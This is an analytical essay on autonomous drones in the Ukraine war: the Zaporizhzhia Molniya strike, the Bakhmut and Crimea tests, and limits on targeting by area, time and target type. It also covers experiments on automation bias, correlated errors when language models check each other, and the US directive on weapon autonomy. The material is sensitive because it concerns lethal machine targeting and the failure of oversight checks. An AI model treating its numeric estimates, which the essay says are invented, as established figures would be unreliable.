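The drone likely had no link to a pilot, and it is fairly likely that it carried software for choosing an aim point. It is much less clear that this software contributed to the deaths, because the drone hit the wall before it reached the station, when it may still have been navigating by landmarks. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone *equipped with* such a system, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) says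 experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, which is too broad a claim if it includes mines.

The number of these drones is uncertain as well. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said on the radio the day after the strike that Russia had begun using AI on ordinary Molniyas "on all fronts" and that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026). That figure includes Molniyas of every kind, and "AI" can also mean software that only holds the drone's course after a pilot has picked the target. Kramer describes the drones over Zaporizhzhia as experimental.

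### A malfunction or an intended attack

The drone malfunctioned when it flew into a building. Kramer quotes the drone expert Vadym Kushnikov, who says that the drone had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects and that a simulated city may not have prepared it for a real apartment block. None of the accounts suggests that the software mistook the wall for a propane tank.

If the drone had worked as intended, though, it would have exploded among propane tanks at a city petrol station and might well have killed more people. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but nobody has reported that this one did, and the local officers describe the targets as civilian. Russian operators intended to attack a place where civilians were likely to be, and the three people died in that attack.

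This limits what the strike can show about human oversight. A pilot watching live video might have noticed people by the wall and turned away, but might also have flown round the building and hit the tanks. Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, nearly all with weapons that people had aimed. Supervision can stop a weapon from doing what its operators don't want, but here they wanted to hit the station.

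Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But the operators also selected the station. A gunner who shells a petrol station doesn't select a victim either, yet is clearly responsible for the shelling. The argument is much stronger for a drone whose operators choose only an area, without knowing what is in it.

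### Two Ukrainian tests

Ukraine appears to have used similar drones two years earlier. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test near Bakhmut to New Scientist (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

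The ten quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to what the company called "Terminator mode", in which they attacked any target they found in a set area. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

The evidence for this is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes from one man, who sells drones and spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Nobody has published wreckage, code or video. People die on contested ground for many reasons, and a body seen from the air the same day does not show how the person died. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* treats Kokhanovskyy's account as confirmation, but the evidence is too weak for that.

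Even if the account is accurate, ten drones produced at most three known hits. The other seven may have found nothing, crashed, struck the same truck, or hit something that the piloted drones did not see. InternetUA notes that it is unclear how well the quadcopters chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots.

The reported safeguards were the boundary of the area, the delay in switching on the attack mode, and the inspection afterwards. Kokhanovskyy mentioned no limit on the type of target. He said, "Everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead," which would include a Ukrainian scout or a farmer.

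Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal, and Kokhanovskyy wants them changed. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still requires a person to act at the last step.

The trials in Crimea are harder to square with those rules. Mykhailo Fedorov had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister when he spoke to the Times at the end of July. He said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. He added that nobody was mass-producing it yet, as Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reports. Perhaps the rules exempt tests, or perhaps somebody has relaxed them. Fedorov described no safeguards. (He also listed this weapon among the technologies he might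 like to work on in the private sector.)

Meduza says there were no reports of deaths from the Crimean strikes. This is only weak evidence that no one died, because the drones could not transmit what they hit and Russia controls the area where they fell.

| | Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Crimea, by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 10 quadcopters | About 6 Molniyas | Unknown |
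| What people chose before launch | An area at the front | A petrol station and, probably, a type of object | Unknown |
| Other reported safeguards | Attack mode off until the front line | None | None |
| How anyone learned the result | Piloted drones looked afterwards | Ukrainians examined bodies and wreckage | Unknown |
| Reported deaths | 2 soldiers | 3 civilians | None |

Some Ukrainian manufacturers are more cautious than Kokhanovskyy. Gordon reports that they consider the risks too high for now, and that one of them asked who would be responsible if a child died.

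### Why a force gives up the link

Armies accept drones without a radio link mainly because of jamming. A jammer fills the drone's radio frequencies with noise, and the pilot loses the video feed, the controls or both. Radio also endangers pilots because the enemy can listen for transmissions, and pilots have become prime targets as drones have come to dominate the battlefield. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect.

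Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes the alternative. The drone's cameras film the ground, its computer matches the pictures with stored terrain data, and a second program compares shapes below with the military hardware it was trained to recognize. None of this needs an outside signal that a jammer could block.

A pilot can keep control of a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the drone has to carry the cable and can fly only as far as it reaches. The pilot can also choose the target by radio and leave the last seconds to software, which works if jamming starts late enough. Some drones can switch between piloted and autonomous flight. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use the Bumblebee, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can work with or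 without a pilot, including under jamming.

Suppose jamming stops seven out of ten piloted drones and the other three hit their targets. Suppose also that, out of ten autonomous drones, six hit the right target, one hits the wrong thing and three crash harmlessly. To a commander counting destroyed trucks, the autonomous drones would look twice as good. Using them may also keep a pilot alive. Fedorov makes this second argument most forcefully, and wants robots and drones to do the fighting "wherever possible" so that soldiers survive.

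People who live near the target would care more about the one drone in ten that hits the wrong thing. But a piloted drone can also harm them, because if it is jammed, it falls with its explosives and no one steering it.

Militaries have also long used weapons that nobody can recall. An artillery shell has no radio link and can't detect what it is about to hit. Kramer mentions experts who think future weapons should be required to have AI, since a weapon that senses its target before striking can at least abort. That argument is reasonable when the software replaces a shell aimed at the same spot. It doesn't cover the quadcopters near Bakhmut, whose operators knew only the area the drones would search for targets, while a gunner knows roughly where a shell will land.

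The technology has moved quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) surveyed both sides' efforts and concluded that the revolution had not yet arrived. Thirteen months later, Ukrainian investigators read target lists from a crashed Molniya drone.

### What people lose with the link

Without a link to the drone, nobody can override its attack. The American aircrew who radioed "Stop shooting at us" to the *Gettysburg* had someone to call. Even if the people by the wall in Zaporizhzhia had reached Russian operators willing to help, those operators could not have stopped the drone.

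The operators also can't tell from the weapon whether it destroyed its target, fell into a field or struck an ambulance. A commander can't order a stand-down in response to a mistake that nobody on that side knows about, so the time to stop grows by however long the news takes to arrive.

There is no record of what a drone saw or targeted unless somebody recovers the wreckage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that in jammed missions nobody can verify this, even afterwards. That is a little too strong, since Ukrainian investigators learned a good deal from a few broken Molniyas. But the wreckage falls on the Ukrainian side, so the Russian engineers who could correct the software don't have the module and must guess what went wrong from news reports and videos.

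A force can recover some of this by sending a piloted drone to look, as the Ukrainians did near Bakhmut. The second drone needs a working link, so inspection is hardest where jamming made the autonomous drone attractive. Inspection also shows only the result. A burnt-out car doesn't show whether the software classified it as a military truck or targeted something beside it.

### Area, time and type of target

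Before launch, operators can still limit where the drone may attack, for how long, and what.

A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 100 metres wide searches a tenth of a square kilometre each minute. If there are three civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it sees six in 20 minutes. If its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in twenty for a military truck, the chance that it mistakes at least one of the six is about 26 per cent, assuming it finds no real target first. Cutting the search to five minutes reduces the chance to about 7 per cent. Moving the 20-minute search to a stretch of front with one civilian vehicle per ten square kilometres reduces it to about 1 per cent.

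These figures are invented, but where a drone searches will usually matter more than how long it searches, because some places have almost no civilians, while any search takes a significant amount of time. The best argument for the Bakhmut test is that the area around a contested front line probably held few civilians, though some of the soldiers there may have been Ukrainian.

A boundary works only if the drone locates itself correctly. A drone that navigates by landmarks may misjudge its position after snowfall, or after shelling has flattened the buildings in its stored images, and it will then also misplace the edge of the permitted area. This is a common-cause failure, because one error makes both the navigation and the safeguard fail. Near Bakhmut, the same kind of error could have switched on the attack mode over Ukrainian trenches.

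Limiting the type of target helps if the type is a military one that civilian objects rarely resemble. "Radar" or "battle tank" is a better target type than "vehicle", and "vehicle" is better than anything that moves. The Molniya apparently had a narrow target type, but that type was propane tanks. Training a drone to recognize propane tanks also doesn't train it to avoid people. Its makers would have to train it separately to detect people and turn away, and it would still fail to detect anyone under a roof.

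Even if the operators in Zaporizhzhia had set all these limits as strictly as possible, the drone would still have hit the wall. The station was a small area, the flight was presumably short, and the collision happened on the way.

### Switching off and keeping a record

A drone can also carry a device that disarms it when its time runs out or it leaves its area. A clock is the better trigger because it does not depend on navigation. It would stop a drone from searching for targets after the battle has moved, but it cannot prevent a wrong attack in the first minutes. A disarmed drone also still leaves explosives where it lands, as did several of the Molniyas that came down in Zaporizhzhia without exploding.

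A recorder would save the last images and the software's reason for choosing a target. It can't prevent the attack it records, and it can help prevent later ones only if someone who can change the software recovers it. The enemy will usually recover it instead, so armies have good reason to encrypt such records or erase them on impact. Either precaution would have left outsiders with almost no idea what the Molniya was looking for. Investigators could read its target list because the Russians had not encrypted it.

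One compromise is to encrypt the recorder's data and give the key to a body that both sides might trust after the war. That would help an eventual inquiry, but far too late to inform the next launch. A drone could also store its last picture and send it in a short burst when it leaves the jammed area, but only if it survives, which a one-way drone doesn't.

### Small waves and withdrawn software

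A force that can't stop a drone in flight can still limit how many it launches before it learns what the first ones did. Suppose 100 drones share a fault that makes a fifth of their attacks wrong. If the force launches them all at once, it should expect about 20 wrong attacks. If it launches ten first, it should expect two, with an 89 per cent chance of at least one. Somebody who sees a wrong attack can then hold back the other 90 drones.

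The difficulty is seeing the results of the attacks. If the force learns the result of only one attack in three, its chance of discovering the fault from the first ten drops to about 50 per cent. If a rarer fault spoils one attack in fifty, the force would have only an 18 per cent chance of discovering it from ten attacks, even if it saw every result. These figures also assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely when ten copies of the same drone fly down the same street.

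Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia in waves, so its commanders had time between them to withdraw a faulty software version. They would have needed a record of which drones carried it. They would also have needed physical access to those drones, because a drone without an antenna can't receive an update over the air.

The pause helps only if developers learn of the fault during it. If one in a hundred of the 30,000 Molniyas that Ukraine shoots down each month had the autonomous software, Russia would be launching at least ten of them a day. At that rate, it would launch at least 70 more during a week's delay in discovering a fault, and at least 490 during the seven weeks between the strike and Kramer's article. Russian developers could have learned much sooner from local reports that a drone had hit a wall and killed three people, but they might not have considered that a fault worth grounding the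 others for, given where they had sent it.

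## Experiments on how well people check machines

A person with a working link to a weapon can stop a mistake only after noticing it. Accident records don't show how often people notice, because nobody counts the errors that reviewers catch or the ones that never come to light. In an experiment, the researchers decide when the machine is wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch and how many they miss.

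### Friend or enemy

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

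In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change it. The researchers told participants that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, regardless of how they had described the adviser.

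Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. Random advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, and people have little reason to change an answer when the adviser agrees. So participants probably changed their answers in a little under half of the cases where the adviser disagreed.

The participants' willingness to follow the adviser is less alarming given that most of them were bad at the task. In practice they averaged 2.65 correct identifications out of five aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing loses little by following an adviser who might know better.

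People with the least background in AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers when AI advised them, compared with 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make a reviewer more trusting, although the researchers only measured what people already knew and did not test the effect of training.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates allow for the cadets' much higher practice scores (77 per cent against 52).

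The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. This is a good habit if such descriptions are accurate, but here the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time. That would be a serious problem, but the figure probably includes cadets who already agreed with the AI. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in 44 per cent of rounds, so it gave advice in about 519 easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 516 rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet, although random advice should have done so in only about half. The same problem would make the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures understate how often people abandoned a correct answer.

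### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants were more easily swayed. In a simulated drone mission, they saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot gave its own answer. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

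The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but not that it would disagree with them at random in half the trials. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 people in a second experiment, held online, did so 67 per cent of the time. The first group's initial answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but their final answers were right in only 54 per cent of the trials in which the robot disagreed. The second group's accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

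With the symbol gone, participants had nothing to check the robot's answer against. Someone who is 65 per cent sure of their own answer and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time should switch when it disagrees, because the chance that their answer is right drops to about 32 per cent. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and they never learned which answers were correct.

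People don't defer to machines about everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. Identifying a target seems more like a technical question, and people may expect a machine to do better at those.

### Sailors awake for a day

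Attention tends to fall during a long watch, especially when there is almost nothing to find. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues tested this in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) with 36 active-duty US military personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. Each participant searched sonar images in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three sessions, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle.

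Participants accepted between 21 and 27 per cent of the false circles they saw, and rejected roughly a fifth of the correct ones. The software did not help them find more targets. When rested, they found 79 per cent with or without it. They did not find fewer as they tired, although they finished the last session in 73 minutes on average, compared with 103 for the first session with the software.

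As the operators tired, they became worse at judging when they were wrong. By the last session, they were more confident in their false alarms than they had been when rested. The Navy uses operators' confidence to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat, and a tired operator's confidence is a less useful guide for that decision.

The experiment can't show whether the software protects tired operators, because nobody searched without it late at night. Each session also contained five main targets, whereas a real search may contain none. The researchers kept the software's error rate secret, so outsiders can't work out how many false targets would get through in an hour.

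### Trust built by a good record

People have good reason to check a machine less after it has been right many times. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

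This result fits Hawley's view that Patriot crews had learned to trust their system too much. But every radiologist saw the ten good suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that good record from the effect a confident suggestion would have had without it.

Much better results are possible. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw 5,264 AI predictions, of which 120 were wrong. The researchers counted 12 cases in which a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error, at most a tenth of the wrong predictions. Both the radiologists and the pathologists could see the original images, so access to the evidence doesn't explain the difference.

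Training alone doesn't stop people from following a machine's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower overall than the rest. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the doctors given errors scored an average of about 28 points lower on the cases that contained them. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

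A warning about uncertainty helped in a later trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, and a score and traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation seemed. The researchers calculated these ratings from the judgements of three other models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

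Showing the machine's reasons may help less. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

### Answering before the machine does

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiments and the drone simulation did this, and many participants still deferred to the machine.

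In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 skin specialists each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited and could revise their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

In 48 cases, the specialist's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Specialists kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. Apparent confirmation similarly misled the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

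Answering before seeing the AI's answer might still have reduced the damage, but Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors did better with AI in either order than with conventional resources, but that doesn't show that the order matters much.

Asking for the reviewer's answer first would also let an army measure how often its officers change their minds after seeing the machine's recommendation, and in which direction. These researchers needed a record of initial answers to measure how often people gave way. If officers see the recommendation first, the army cannot tell from an approval alone whether they considered it carefully or didn't think about it at all.

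### Hurry, and skills that fade

Reviewers in a hurry have less chance to check, but Holbrook's participants deferred even though they could think for as long as they liked. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers 3 or 4 percentage points more often, but those rounds had both time limits and better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

In the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants in the first experiment scored 25 points higher on accuracy when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted 93 per cent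 of the chatbot's correct answers and 80 per cent of its incorrect ones. In the second experiment, time pressure lowered unaided performance, but a faulty chatbot worsened performance with or without time pressure. Giving officers more than the 20 seconds reported from Gaza would therefore help only if they used the extra time to check.

In the third experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each answer whether it was right. People overruled the faulty chatbot more often, but the chatbot still made them less accurate. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training with planted errors, in which an instructor slips in bad advice and afterwards shows the trainees what they missed. None of the experiments compared people with and without such training.

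All of these experiments were too short to show whether people lose skill by relying on a machine. The West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who had repeatedly relied on AI became worse at finding problems without it. Regular practice without the machine is an obvious remedy, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Does a second reviewer help?

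Two reviewers will catch more errors than one unless they miss exactly the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula. If the reviewers miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose a machine proposes 100 wrong targets, and each reviewer alone would miss 40 of them:

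| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Extra errors the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

None of these experiments measured how correlated two people's errors are when they check the same machine output. The correlation is probably well above zero, because a persuasive wrong suggestion will mislead many people. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80 per cent of mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so even if their errors were uncorrelated, two of them would both be wrong about 64 per cent of the time. Two of the most experienced radiologists would both be wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

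Hiding the machine's suggestion from one of the two reviewers would probably be better. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone were wrong 30 per cent of the time (an invented figure), and errors were again uncorrelated, that radiologist and one who saw the machine's wrong suggestion would both be wrong only 24 per cent of the time. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer either, or the two may fail together, as the F-15 pilots did when they shot down the Black Hawks in 1994.

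A force also has to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. The table assumes that either one can stop an attack. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of legitimate targets, and their errors are independent, together they will stop nearly 10 per cent of legitimate attacks. Commanders under pressure may prefer to let the senior reviewer decide, but then the other reviewer helps only by changing the senior one's mind.

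### Does a second model count?

A second AI model is cheaper than a second officer and doesn't get tired. Gorbett and colleagues tested how often two models accept the same false statement, using 15 openly available models from five families. They examined the models' text answers and used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The lower correlation barely reduced how often both models were wrong. Both accepted 9.8 per cent of the false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in pairs from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

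The formula helps explain why. Suppose one model misses 10 per cent of errors and the other misses 5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 0.5 per cent of errors. With a correlation of 0.26 that share rises to 2.2 per cent, and with 0.36 it rises to 2.9 per cent. Choosing a model from another family helps a little, but choosing a more accurate one may help more.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much independent information as two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Some of that gap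 must come from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model was right on 98 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Better models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

A second model trained on similar data is therefore a partial check, not an independent one. It can still be useful. The traffic light that helped the doctors in Pakistan came from three models that presumably make some of the same mistakes as ChatGPT. These tests all used language models, though, and two programs that identify vehicles in images could share more or fewer errors.

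Gorbett and colleagues also asked each question in two opposite ways. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong once, and a person can see this without knowing the answer. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and this test alone could prove that at least 11 per cent were. The test can't catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that calls a school a barracks and also denies that it is a school.

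### What a laboratory can't reproduce

The students and online volunteers in these experiments face no danger, and nobody dies if they are wrong. Fear could make people accept the machine's answer too readily or ignore it, as the crew of the *Vincennes* ignored Aegis. The serving sonar operators and West Point cadets are more like the people who would oversee autonomous weapons, but they were not under attack either.

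The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a military should accept. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong half the time. Researchers use high error rates because rare errors take many trials to study. If the advice had been wrong once in a thousand rounds, the 236 cadets would have seen about two errors in their combined 2,360 rounds.

A machine with a lower fault rate causes fewer wrong attacks, but reviewers may also catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose two machines each make 1,000 recommendations. Half of the first machine's recommendations are wrong and its reviewers accept a fifth of those, so 100 errors get through. Only one of the second machine's recommendations is wrong, but its reviewers have stopped checking, so that error gets through. The second machine is much safer, although its reviewers would look far worse in an experiment.

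That comparison assumes the fault rate stays low. A fault in a new software version, or one that appears only in unfamiliar terrain, could produce many errors in a row just after a long good record. The radiologists faced a mild form of this, since they saw only ten good suggestions before the errors began, while an operator might have seen ten thousand. An army could test how such an operator would react by running exercises over several months, planting errors at a realistic rate and then suddenly making them common.

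The aircraft experiments also did not test for errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Participants always gave their own answer first, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people would notice something the AI had missed. An officer reviewing a target list has to notice what is missing when the list describes a building correctly but leaves out the families sheltering inside.

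## What the US directive and the Geneva draft require

Governments can make rules about how to test an autonomous weapon, who must supervise it and what to do after it attacks the wrong target. The best-known national rules are in Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which binds the American armed forces. Diplomats in Geneva are working on a draft that could apply to many more countries, but it is not yet binding.

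### The version in force

The Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012, made small changes in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

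The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of what the update may contain. It calls for faster adoption of military AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change one without official knowledge and approval.

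This protects the military from a supplier that withdraws its product in the middle of a war. But it also means that a manufacturer who discovers a dangerous fault cannot switch off the affected weapons and has to persuade an official to do it. The memorandum does not name that official. It defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and repairing malfunctions, but never uses the term again. (A classified annex was due within 90 days and may do so.)

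### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive's central rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the weapon's commanders and operators. The rule is meant to prevent weapons from attacking unintended targets. As Human Rights Watch (2023) objected, the Pentagon has not explained what level is appropriate or who decides. The 2023 version also replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official said the change was only a matter of house style.

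US allies use similarly flexible wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Some flexibility is necessary, because a crew using a gun to shoot down missiles has less time to decide than a crew using a drone to hunt parked trucks. But an officer can't determine from the word "appropriate" whether 20 seconds is enough time to review a target.

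The rule also concerns what the weapon's design allows, and a crew might not use the judgment that the design permits. Patriot's semi-automatic mode let crews refuse to fire in 2003, but the Army had taught them to trust the computer. The rule does not address a fault that appears after the weapon is in service, unless someone realizes that the fault has taken away the operators' ability to judge.

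### Testing, and testing again

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. These requirements address design faults, unfamiliar situations and deception.

The Pentagon's directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not require the lowest possible failure rate. That is sensible, because any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target. But the directive sets no number, and leaves it to the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds. Demonstrating a threshold of one wrong attack in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 tests without a wrong attack, so the number chosen would determine how much testing a programme has to pay for.

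The Pentagon's director of operational testing approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the weapons meet the standard. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). With far fewer testers, the office would probably have to examine fewer weapons or examine each less thoroughly.

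After the first operational tests, engineers must test any further change to make sure it has not weakened a critical safety feature. These tests are meant to catch faults introduced by updates, and would not catch an unnoticed fault that was in the software from the beginning, because only a change triggers them.

The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. If this rule had existed in 2003 and been applied strictly, moving Patriots into airspace crowded with friendly aircraft should have led to new tests.

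The US directive provides for faults that appear in service. Before senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, they must verify that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. This shortens the repair, but engineers can start only after somebody reports the fault.

### Stopping at the limits

A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must stop.

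The duty to limit where and how long a weapon operates is meant to stop it from searching after the battle has moved. Unlike the other duties, it also limits the damage from undiscovered faults, because the weapon stops when it reaches a limit even if nobody knows it is making mistakes. It gives no protection within those limits, so a drone could destroy three ambulances in the right valley before its time runs out and still comply.

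### Training the operators

The services must certify that operators know what a weapon can do and where it fails. The weapon's controls must clearly show what it will do by itself, what state it is in, and how to switch its functions on and off.

These requirements address the kind of confusion that led to Lieutenant White's death near Karbala, where an officer did not realize readying the launchers would fire them. They would also have applied to the *Gettysburg*, whose new watch did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. A display that showed "IFF unreliable" beside every unidentified track would have given the crew reason to doubt what they saw.

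The directive requires the services to review their training periodically but sets no deadline for telling operators about a new fault. White died only ten days after the Tornado was lost, so a yearly review of training would not have helped him.

### Senior review and its exemptions

The US directive's strictest rule applies to weapons outside a short list of familiar uses. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

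They check the design, test results, training and legal review, and whether the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. This institutional review can stop a bad weapon before anyone acquires it in large numbers.

Four uses need no senior review:

| Exempt use | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous attack on targets an operator has selected | A drone whose pilot picks the target before the software locks on |
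| Supervised defence of bases, or of ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks | Phalanx, and Patriot's automatic mode against missiles |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels | An automatic gun protecting a robot ship |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that disables drones |

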